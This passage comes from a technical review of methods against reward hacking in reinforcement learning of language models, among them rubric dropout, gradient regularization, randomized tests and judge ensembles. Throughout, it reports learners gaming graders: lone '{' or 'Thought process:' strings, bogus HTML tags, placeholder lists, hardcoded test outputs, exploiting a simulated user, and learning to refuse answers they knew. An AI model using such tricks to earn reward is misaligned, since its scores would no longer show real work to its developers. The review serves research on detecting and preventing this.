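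A tutor program that picks one of 31 lessons at random and then follows it word for word would have the same weakness, because the learner could recognize the lesson from its first sentence and recite the rest.

Sticky actions also don't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing. In some games, an agent can get more points by repeating a small reward forever than by pursuing the game's goal, and this doesn't require exact timing. Ecoffet and colleagues found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Of their 57 runs that completed the first level, 51 reached their highest score this way. The researchers removed those solutions before training a network with noise, so it isn't clear whether the noise would have stopped the network from using the bug.

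### A simulated user at two temperatures

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle requests such as changing a booking. The agent talks to a user played by an LLM and updates a database. A program then compares the database with the correct final state, so the agent can't earn reward just by sounding convincing. It can still exploit the simulated user, for example by finding wording that reliably gets extra hints.

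To test this, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user, once at temperature 0.1 and once at 1.0. The agent trained at 0.1 learned faster and earned more reward. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 playing the user. On the retail tasks, the score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, while the score of the agent trained at 1.0 stayed stable or improved and eventually overtook it. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in the test, the score of the agent trained at 0.1 did not decline.

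The agent's scores with GPT-4.1 as the user fell after step 700, which suggests that the agent had adapted to habits of DeepSeek-V3.2. If GPT-4.1 were only a more difficult user, the scores would have been lower throughout. But this is a single ablation on part of the training data, and Zeng and colleagues report it mainly as curves, from which they infer that the agent exploited the simulator's phrasing.

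The experiment supports using a high temperature for simulated users, even though a low one has advantages for judges. The agent can read a random reply and adapt to it, but a random score arrives after the answer is finished. Random users still add some noise to the reward, because the user may be more helpful in one conversation about a task than in another. They also make comparisons between agents less precise.

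Raising the temperature mostly varies the wording. If a model playing a customer tends to reveal its order number whenever the agent asks twice, it will probably do so at any temperature. Zeng and colleagues suggest using different models to play the user, varying the user's personality, and having the user make mistakes or interrupt, but they did not test any of these. *MIMESIS* (2026) and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) train agents with specially trained user simulators, which changes much more than the amount of randomness.

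The main LOGIGEN agent, trained at temperature 1.0, scored 79.5% on τ²-Bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, the same model it had trained with. In the ablation, testing with that model did not reveal the decline.

### Dropping criteria from a rubric

Generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in rubrics for all kinds of questions, so a single trick can work on many prompts. If a learner discovers that a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies this criterion, it can earn the reward wherever the criterion appears, whatever the content. Rubric Dropout, from Yang and colleagues, leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward, which is meant to make such tricks less reliable.

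At each training step, the method removes a chosen fraction *f* of a prompt's criteria, always leaving at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The medical and scientific rubrics in the experiments averaged about 30 and 27 criteria, respectively. The judge still grades all the criteria in one call, so dropout adds no grading work, and the builder can keep recording the score on the full rubric.

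All 16 answers to a prompt share the same selection of criteria, called the mask. Suppose two answers are identical, and both satisfy criterion A but not criterion B. If one answer's mask kept only A and the other's kept only B, they would score 1 and 0, and GRPO would treat the first answer as better. With a shared mask, they always get the same score.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge. Every 20 steps, the proxy judge and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the learner's answers to questions from other benchmarks, always on the full rubric. HealthBench-Hard has 1,000 medical prompts with criteria written by physicians, and ResearchQA supplied 368 research questions that were not in the training data. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A criterion counts as overclaimed if the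 proxy judge accepted it and the gold judge did not.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, gold score | Overclaimed | ResearchQA, gold score | Overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout at 50% raised the gold score by 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on the scientific ones. The reward on the full training rubric stayed within 2 points of the standard run, so the gain didn't come simply from the learner training less.

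The gains were largest on criteria that require real content. On ResearchQA, the gold judge accepted 56% of comparison criteria, up from 42%, while its acceptance of criteria asking for examples rose only from 60% to 63%. Late in training, answers from the standard run were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to the scientific questions ran to the length limit.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the gold score of the standard run fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. With 50% dropout, it fell 16.4 points, about a quarter less. When the runs continued to two full passes through the data, the one with dropout stayed ahead.

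They also tried five dropout rates on the medical questions.

| Criteria dropped | Change in gold score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +0.6 points |
| 30% | +1.0 |
| 40% | +0.4 |
| 50% | +2.0 |
| 60% | −0.5 |

Yang and colleagues recommend a dropout rate of 30% to 50%. They think 60% failed because it left too few criteria to cover everything that makes an answer good. But almost every figure comes from a single run, and results varied a lot in the one setting they repeated. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both with 50% dropout, had gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the standard run. The sweep therefore doesn't show whether 30% or 50% is better, and the 2-point gain at 8 billion parameters could be chance. The evidence from ResearchQA is stronger, since dropout at either rate helped at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

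### Why dropout can do more than add noise

Dropout may seem to be just another kind of noise that the learner can average out. To see how it differs, let *w*ₖ be the weight of criterion *k*, and let *δ*ₖ be an answer's verdict on it (0 or 1) minus the average verdict in the group. Apart from a constant factor, the answer's lead over its group is

*u* = Σ *w*ₖ*δ*ₖ.

Dropout multiplies each term by *m*ₖ, which is 1 with probability 1 − *f* and 0 with probability *f*. The average of *m*ₖ is 1 − *f*. Since *m*ₖ² is the same as *m*ₖ, its variance is (1 − *f*) − (1 − *f*)² = *f*(1 − *f*). If the criteria drop out independently, their variances add up:

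average lead = (1 − *f*)*u*

variance of the lead = *f*(1 − *f*) Σ *w*ₖ²*δ*ₖ².

Suppose two answers each have a lead of 1 under the full rubric. The first gets it all from a single criterion, and the second gets 0.1 from each of ten criteria. With 50% dropout, both have an average lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows the learning of single-criterion tricks, although they call this an intuition and not an established mechanism.

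They also note that the variance peaks at *f* = 0.5, the best rate in their sweep, but they don't rely on this match. It may well be a coincidence, because GRPO rescales the scores, and the noise relative to the average lead grows with √(*f*/(1 − *f*)), which keeps rising past *f* = 0.5.

The formula describes the lead before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the average. Suppose a group has two answers that differ only in that one starts with a tidy summary. When the mask drops the criterion for organization, both get the same score and the learner learns nothing from the pair. Otherwise, the answer with the summary gets its usual advantage. Because the mask keeps the criterion half the time, that answer's average advantage is half of what it would be without dropout.

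Now suppose one answer is better than the other on ten criteria. At least one of the ten survives in 99.9% of independent draws. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the better answer gets the same advantage whether one criterion survives or all ten do. Dropout shifts the average training signal away from single-criterion tricks and toward answers that are better in many ways. The effect is less clear-cut with larger groups and mixed verdicts, and no experiment has isolated it.

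Neither case penalizes the learner for the summary. It still earns reward, though less often, which fits the decline that remained. Dropout can't help against a habit that raises the judge's scores on every criterion, such as a confident tone, because any selection of criteria would reward it. *MetaRubric* (2026) lists random dropout among existing remedies but instead makes credit depend explicitly on whether the answer covers and supports the required content.

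Concentrating the reward on fewer criteria seems to have the opposite effect to dropout. Yang and colleagues tested a version of POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ most. Its gold score on the medical questions was 27.0%, below the standard run's 28.2%, and it had the highest rate of overclaiming. They suggest that the criteria on which answers differ may be the ones the learner is starting to exploit. This is weak evidence against POW3R itself, because they simplified the method and ran it only once.

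### Near-copies of a criterion

Rubrics written by models often contain overlapping criteria. One medical rubric in the experiments is used to grade answers about the typical age of children with a common elbow injury. One of its 16 criteria requires the answer to explain that loose ligaments contribute to the injury, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If dropout removes only one of these, the same sentence can still earn reward under the other.

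If each of *r* near-copies of a criterion drops out independently with probability *f*, all of them drop out with probability *f*ʳ. For three copies and 50% dropout, that is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so a trick that satisfies all three still earns something on 87.5% of steps. Rubric Dropout removes a fixed number of criteria, so the chance of losing all three is slightly lower. If it removes 15 of 30 criteria, that chance is (15 × 14 × 13)/(30 × 29 × 28), or 11.2%.

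Block Dropout groups similar criteria into blocks and keeps or removes each block as a whole, so the three copies disappear together 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues build the blocks once, before training. An embedding model turns the text of each criterion into a list of numbers, and criteria with similar enough numbers go into the same block. The researchers then split very large blocks, because a chain of similarities can connect criteria that merely share a topic.

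Repetition among the criteria makes ordinary dropout much less effective. In a check on answers to eight prompts, dropping half of the criteria independently removed only 20% of the variation in reward within a group. The estimate for dropping them in blocks is about 30%. At a 50% dropout rate, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject.

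The largest of these gains is on the medical questions at 4 billion parameters, where each method was run twice and the gain comes from comparing the later runs. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout did 1.1 points worse. Averaged over both pairs, the gain is about 0.9 points. Block Dropout did better in all five of the other comparisons, so a small benefit is plausible.

Similar wording also doesn't reliably show which criteria a learner can satisfy with one trick. "Uses clear headings" and "is easy to follow" share few words, but the same template might satisfy both. Blocks based on the judge's verdicts could catch such pairs. In the check on eight prompts, the correlation between a dropped criterion and its closest surviving match averaged 0.41 with independent dropout and 0.07 with verdict-based blocks. The researchers did not train a learner with these blocks.

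### Rewriting the criteria during training

Unlike dropout, evolving rubrics can add a requirement that the rubric's author forgot, because a model keeps writing new criteria as the learner changes. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses this method to train a model that researches questions and writes long answers. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu's rubrics gain negative rules for exploits that show up during training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the rubric generator along with the learner within every training step.

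This flexibility takes more compute than dropout. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), runs with the rubric method from DR Tulu used the most compute per step of any baseline, because the judge checked every answer against every rubric in the current collection. New criteria can also contradict or nearly repeat old ones. When one criterion rewards a feature that another penalizes, the reward and penalty cancel out, and GRPO has little difference between answers to learn from.

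*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that an evolving rubric also reacts only to what the learner has already done. Its method instead simulates an exploiting learner while writing the rubric and repairs the defects before training starts. Yang and colleagues did not compare dropout with any method that rewrites criteria, so it remains unclear which gives more protection for the same budget.

### Regularizing the learner instead

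A builder can also leave the teacher unchanged and make the learner less inclined to settle on fragile tricks. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this by changing the quantity that training maximizes. If *J* is the average reward and ∇*J* is its gradient, which shows how steeply the reward changes when the learner's parameters change, they maximize

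*J* − *γ*‖∇*J*‖²,

where *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favors flat regions, where small changes to the learner make little difference to its reward.

They argue that the true quality of an answer seldom changes abruptly between similar answers. If a few extra brackets turn a failing answer into an excellent one, the judge is probably wrong. A learner that depends on such a jump is in a region where the judge's score changes steeply, so penalizing steepness steers it away. They prove a version of this for actions that vary continuously. Text does not vary continuously, so the support for language models comes from experiments.

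To estimate the penalty, they take a small trial step along the gradient, measure the gradient again and compare the two gradients. In one set-up, this increased the time for one update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole training step became about 1% slower.

The experiment most similar to the others here trained Qwen2.5 models to solve GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The reward came either from rules or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the correct answer and scored responses from 1 to 5. The KL penalty in the table is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

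| Method | 0.5B learner, judge | 1.5B learner, judge | 0.5B learner, rules | 1.5B learner, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, the larger learner lost almost all its ability to solve the problems when trained with the judge, and the smaller one got high scores from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage, but both learners still did worse than those trained with rules. The results are averages of three runs for the smaller learner but come from a single run for the larger one.

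The gradient grew as the exploitation began, so its size might serve as a warning sign. Ackermann and colleagues caution that it could mislead, because some wrong answers may lie in a flat region. The penalty would then lead the learner toward those answers while the gradient stayed small. The researchers didn't observe this, but a grader that accepts any answer containing a certain keyword might cause it, because thousands of variants would earn the same reward.

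No experiment compares gradient regularization with dropout. Gradient regularization is more practical for graders that give a single verdict, because they have no criteria to drop. A builder could use both methods, since dropout changes the reward and gradient regularization changes the update, but no experiment has tested the combination either.

### Unit tests, judge prompts and hidden checks

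The same idea should apply to other parts of a grader. A builder could draw different unit tests at each step, reword the judge's instructions or add checks at random. No published experiment seems to compare a learner trained with such a randomized grader to one trained with a fixed version, so the case for these methods rests on arithmetic.

Fixed tests are still common. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), a model writes a set of test inputs for each problem once, and training reuses them at every step. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) has most of what is needed to generate new tests during training. For each problem, a model writes ten programs that generate 15 inputs each, and trusted human solutions supply the expected outputs, giving up to 150 tests per problem.

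Suppose the grader draws three of those 150 tests at each step. A program that only contains the expected outputs for three tests would pass only if the grader drew exactly those three, a chance of one in 551,300. A genuine solution with a rare bug that makes it fail three of the 150 tests would still pass 94% of the time. Running all 150 tests would catch both programs every time. Random draws therefore mainly save computing when the full set of tests is too slow to run, and the grader should use the same draw for all programs in a group.

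Researchers have mostly used hidden tests to measure exploitation. When Khalifa and colleagues looked for cheating on ordinary programming problems, a program that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones could merely have a bug, so they had a language model compare it with both sets of tests before counting it as cheating. A hidden test is no longer an independent measure once it influences the reward, so a builder who randomizes over hidden tests needs to keep other hidden tests out of training altogether.

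Rewording a judge's instructions helps only if the versions make different mistakes. Suppose an honest answer passes under all ten versions and a lone "{" passes under three. Choosing a version at random for each group lowers the average reward for the "{" to 0.3 and leaves the honest answer at 1. If all ten accept the "{", its reward stays at 1. The optimizer that Wahi observed filled its explanations with vocabulary that the judge rewarded, and ten rewordings that all mention that vocabulary would probably reward it just as much. Before training, a builder can check whether the mistakes differ by submitting the suspect answers from the audit under every version. Combining several judges also helps only if their errors differ.

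### Design rules with some support

The best-supported rule is to randomize whatever the learner must predict to use a shortcut, and to keep randomizing it throughout the episode. The Atari results clearly support both parts of the rule. For a scripted tutor, the rule means varying the requests and replies within a lesson as well as the choice of lesson.

Randomness should also do little harm to an honest learner. A builder can easily test this by running a competent reference solution with the randomness on and off. If the solution's score drops sharply with the randomness on, the randomness has made the task itself harder or removed information the learner needs. Recording the full-rubric score during dropout would also reveal a learner that was neglecting part of the rubric.

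Answers that the algorithm compares should face the same random draw. For rubrics, this follows from how GRPO works, but Yang and colleagues did not train a learner with separate masks to measure the harm. Noise experiments by Plesner and colleagues give some indirect support, since errors on individual answers seemed to do more damage than errors that affected a whole group. With a simulated user, the builder can at least give every conversation in a group the same request, personality and starting information.

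Parts of the teacher that reward the same behavior should be kept or dropped together, but the parts kept in each draw have to cover enough of the task. Both points rest on the rubric experiments, where dropping criteria in blocks helped slightly and 60% dropout hurt slightly. Short rubrics need particular care, because removing half of six criteria leaves only three.

The evidence on when to add randomness is mixed. Ecoffet and colleagues first searched Montezuma's Revenge without randomness, which let them return to a promising point in the game and explore from there. They then trained a network to achieve the same scores with random starts and sticky actions. All five networks trained on ten solutions each succeeded, compared with 40% of those trained on one. The resulting average of 43,763 points was almost four times the previous record. Starting with a predictable teacher can therefore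 work when success is rare, if later training is random enough to make memorized solutions fail.

Yang and colleagues mention the opposite schedule for rubrics, with heavy dropout at first and none at the end, but did not try it. Their curves give little reason to expect much from it. Runs with and without dropout reached similar peaks and separated only afterwards, so dropout helped most late in training, when this schedule would have removed it.

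## Using several teachers at once

Rubric dropout in effect trains a learner with many partial versions of one grader, but every version uses the same judge. A builder can also add graders from other developers, or graders that work differently. An answer that exploits one grader may fail with another, so combining graders should keep learners from exploiting any quirk the graders don't share. Experiments support this, but they also show that LLM judges share many quirks.

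### Five ways to combine graders

Suppose five graders each score an answer 0 or 1. The table shows the reward for tricks that fool some or all of them, and for a correct answer that one grader rejects.

| Rule | Trick fools one | Trick fools three | Trick fools all five | Right answer, one rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
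| Average minus half the variance (a penalty for disagreement) | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, one grader per step | 1 on one step in five | 1 on three steps in five | 1 | 1 on four steps in five |

No rule for combining scores stops a trick that fools all five graders. Taking the minimum score blocks every trick that at least one grader catches, but it also lets a single strict grader reject right answers. A majority vote is unaffected by one grader's mistake in either direction, but it gives full reward to a trick that fools at least three graders.

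Averaging scores protects less than the table suggests if the learner trains with GRPO, which divides by the spread of scores in a group. When seven of eight answers to a hard problem score 0, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.5 whether it scores 0.2 or 1. If a trick fools only one of five graders, averaging would therefore reinforce it as strongly as using that grader alone, whereas rotating the graders would reinforce it on only one step in five.

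### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested most of these rules on ensembles, which are groups of models that score the same answer. The researchers trained five copies of a small reward model on the same data, changing only the random seed. A much larger reward model stood in for people, labeling the training data and later providing the gold score. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.

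They first had a learner write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one the ensemble scored highest. This improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones, compared with using a single reward model. With flipped labels, the gold score still declined eventually when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not when they used the minimum score or penalized disagreement.

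In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement reduced the decline but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model stopped it without making the learner noticeably worse. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the learner considerably worse. Ensembles of four and five reward models did about equally well, and better than ensembles of three.

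Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model.

In one test, reward models each picked the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared the pick with the starting model's summary. The larger model preferred the pick 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did. In reinforcement learning, the researchers varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Learners that moved further away often got lower scores from the larger model if their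 reward came from a single reward model or an ensemble with shared pretraining. With separate pretraining, this happened only when the reward models were of the smallest size. The rule for combining an ensemble's scores mattered less, though averaging them was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

Taking the minimum also requires the reward models to score on a common scale. A reward model is trained only on which of two answers is better, and adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt doesn't change which answer scores higher. The minimum might then always come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

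Even ensembles whose members were pretrained separately failed to prevent five bad habits. A learner trained to be helpful put about half of its answers in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the learner was rewarded for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but that training pushes the learner's answers far from that boundary, where all the members can make the same mistake.

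The gold score can share the ensemble's errors too. A separate judge that had not been trained on the preference data detected more exploitation than the larger reward model, which was trained on the same data as the ensemble.

### Averaging four language models

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble of general language models from different families. They asked each model whether the learner's answer was correct and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. When the learner evaluated its own answers, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from about 30% to over 90%, which was about as good as a learner trained with the correct answers.

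With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The learner repeated its final answer and filled its solutions with claims that it was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from the learner and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the learner found empty patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted.

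This is stronger evidence against averaging than it may seem, because an average of logarithms weights a confident rejection heavily. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. Still, the result comes from only one panel of fairly small models, one of which was the learner.

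Giving the evaluator better information did help. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the evaluation prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, however, using a perfect grader on every tenth step only slowed the worst collapse. The form of the reward may explain part of the difference. A logarithmic reward can penalize a wrong answer extremely heavily when the evaluator has the correct answer, while a verifier's reward never goes below 0.

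### Why nine judges can be worth two

Gupta and Joshi cite Kohli's (2026) finding, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that nine leading LLM judges carry about two effective votes. The judges came from seven model families. Two of the four sets of questions, including the main one, asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of these questions had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label. Kohli then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors and averaged it over the 36 pairs.

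The number of effective votes follows from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance *σ*² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*, the average error of *n* judges has variance

(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For *m* independent judges the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is the definition Kohli uses. On RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers, the average correlation was 0.44. Nine judges were therefore worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52, or 1.99 independent ones. On the main set of sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.391 and the result 2.18. Adding more judges hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.44, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.3.

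All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On the other three sets of questions, the best judge beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, but a builder would need trusted labels to identify that judge.

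Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation between families was 0.389, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors more similar. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

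*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the same formula to newer models. Its table for 400 RewardBench pairs includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
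| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All six plus the five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The strongest judges made the fewest errors, but their errors overlapped the most. The errors of strong and small judges were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, so mixing the two kinds of judge doubled the number of effective votes. The mixed panel was still less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok on their own, because the small models added many errors.

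The number of effective votes therefore measures how much independent information a panel contains, and it can rise even when the panel becomes less accurate. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong more often. The majority vote became less reliable, yet the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

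### Errors that every judge shares

When judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong score. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Suppose every judge adds the same bonus for a confident tone. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were better, so no calculation based on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Penalizing disagreement does not reduce this bonus, because every judge adds the same amount.

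Afrin and Shihab also study programs that pick the highest-scoring of *K* answers. Under their assumptions, the panel overrates the chosen answer by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average, apart from any constant bias, where *v* is an upper bound on the variance of the panel's average error. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 have roughly half the *v* of one judge. Halving *v* lets ln *K* double, which means squaring *K*, before the limit returns to its old value. The panel's limit for about 10,000 answers is therefore the same as a single judge's limit for 100. Nine independent judges would reach that limit only at 100⁹ answers. Reinforcement learning probably searches more effectively than picking the best of *K* answers, because it builds on whatever has worked.

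Judges can also share a tendency to reject right answers, and a learner can pick that up. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two learners, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Judges without an answer key accepted or rejected each answer. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. At normal settings, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that its learners never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter, until they accepted only 35% of the untrained learner's answers.

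The strict judges rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only twelve about such capitals that the learner could already answer correctly. One judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. After training with that judge, the 8-billion-parameter learner refused to answer 98% of the untrained questions about former capitals that it had answered correctly before. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

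Yue and Vance then replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five judges from different developers. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two learners declined to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. When the researchers instead rejected answers at random, so that the learners abstained equally often, the learners declined to name 19% and 50%. This difference did not show in overall accuracy or the rate of abstention.

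### Mixing different kinds of grader

Rules and judges tend to make different errors, so they should complement each other better than two judges would. The effect depends on whether an answer needs approval from one grader or both. In a test by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, the rules had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while the LLM verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If either grader can accept an answer, as in the hybrid that Huang and colleagues proposed, the false positive rate stays at 33.6%, and the false negative rate falls to 1.7%, assuming the two graders' wrong rejections are independent. If both must accept, there are no false positives, but under the same assumption they wrongly reject 24.9% of right answers.

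Another option is to add the rewards together. Rentschler and Roberts trained a learner on questions about short texts, with a reward for matching the reference answer exactly. In a second run, they added a reward for answers that the learner itself, acting as judge, judged to be supported by the text. On a separate test with texts that contradict common knowledge, the second learner scored 70.4% and the first 61.8%. On the original kinds of question, the second averaged 57.0% and the first 62.1%. This controlled comparison of a rule with a rule plus a judge measures the effect of changing the learner's goals, but it doesn't show whether the combination is harder to exploit.

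Gupta and Joshi review more direct evidence from learners that use their own most common answer as the answer key. Training this way often collapses in long runs. Requiring a Lean proof of the most common answer gave almost the same results as training with true answers, for example an average of 35.40 compared with 35.56 on nine benchmarks. Supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another experiment, a model graded the learner's reasoning steps. The learner exploited this grader when it provided the whole reward, but not when it graded only groups in which every answer had failed.

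Builders can also give the same judge different information. Zhao and colleagues found that hiding the question made a judge reject far more near-empty answers on mathematics problems, so it might help to pair a judge that sees the question with one that does not. They did not train a learner this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has one model play two debaters in front of a weaker judge that stays fixed. The judge sees objections to an answer as well as the answer, and the paper reports less reward hacking.

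Hard limits on a judge's score are common but have little experimental support. *AgentTune* (2026), a set of tools for training agents that look up documents, caps the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the documents. A learner could avoid the cap by copying a word or two. The paper reports no controlled test of the cap, and Wahi has none for his mechanical checks.

### Rotating graders during training

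*AgentTune* also draws the judge's instructions at random for each call, so that a learner cannot adapt to one fixed set. The tools mainly use this judge for evaluation, and the paper reports no controlled test of the random draws either. If the judge scores answers in separate calls, it can score two answers to the same prompt under different instructions, which makes their scores harder to compare.

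No published experiment seems to compare a learner trained with rotating judges to one trained with the same judges in a fixed combination. The closest evidence is from Egashira and colleagues, who alternated a flawed grader with a perfect one, but a builder with several imperfect judges has no reliable grader to include in the rotation. Gupta and Joshi report that methods that weight judges by the correlation between their errors are also untested in reinforcement learning.

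### Choosing a second grader

A builder should choose a second grader by how rarely it accepts the wrong answers the first one accepts. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this, and so is overall error correlation, which mixes wrong acceptances with wrong rejections and common answers with rare ones.

In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, their fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%. If a builder adds a second judge and rewards an answer only when both accept it, the published rates for each judge set limits on how often a trick could still succeed.

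| Second judge | Both accept "{" | Both accept "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own base model | 0% to 13% | 0% to 37% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 48% to 63% | Close to 0% |
| xVerify | At most 0.4% | At most 0.4% |

The much larger Qwen3.6 would be a poor second judge for a learner that tends to write "{" and a good one for a learner that tends to write "Thought process:". The builder can get exact figures instead of these ranges by running both judges on the same answers, including wrong answers sampled from the learner, and measuring the share of each kind that both accept. The builder then uses that share in place of the false-positive rate to calculate exposure.

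The builder should also count the right answers that both judges reject, sorted by topic, because the five-judge panel would have looked harmless in an overall average. The count is worth repeating during training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less as the learner changed, so an overlap measured at the start may not last.

If every available judge accepts the same trick, using more of them will not help. The builder then needs a rule that rejects the trick, or correct answers for at least some of the problems.

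## Training partners that learn together

Most of the graders in the previous sections stayed fixed while the learner trained. When the teacher also learns, the two can settle on habits that earn full reward but mean nothing to anyone else. Researchers have studied this mainly in small communication games, where they can check what each side has learned.

The usual setup is the Lewis signaling game, named after the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker sees an object and sends a message. A listener sees the message but not the object, and must identify the object by listing its properties or picking it out from several candidates. If the listener succeeds, both get the same reward. The symbols have no meaning at the start, so any code works as long as both sides use it. The listener is in effect the speaker's teacher, because the speaker earns reward only for messages that the listener interprets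 correctly.

### Full reward for an empty code

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, used a two-way version of the game with 64 objects. Each object had one of four colors, one of four styles and one of four shapes. The researchers gave one network the object and told the other which two properties to identify. The second network could ask two questions, each one symbol long. The researchers kept a fifth of the objects out of training.

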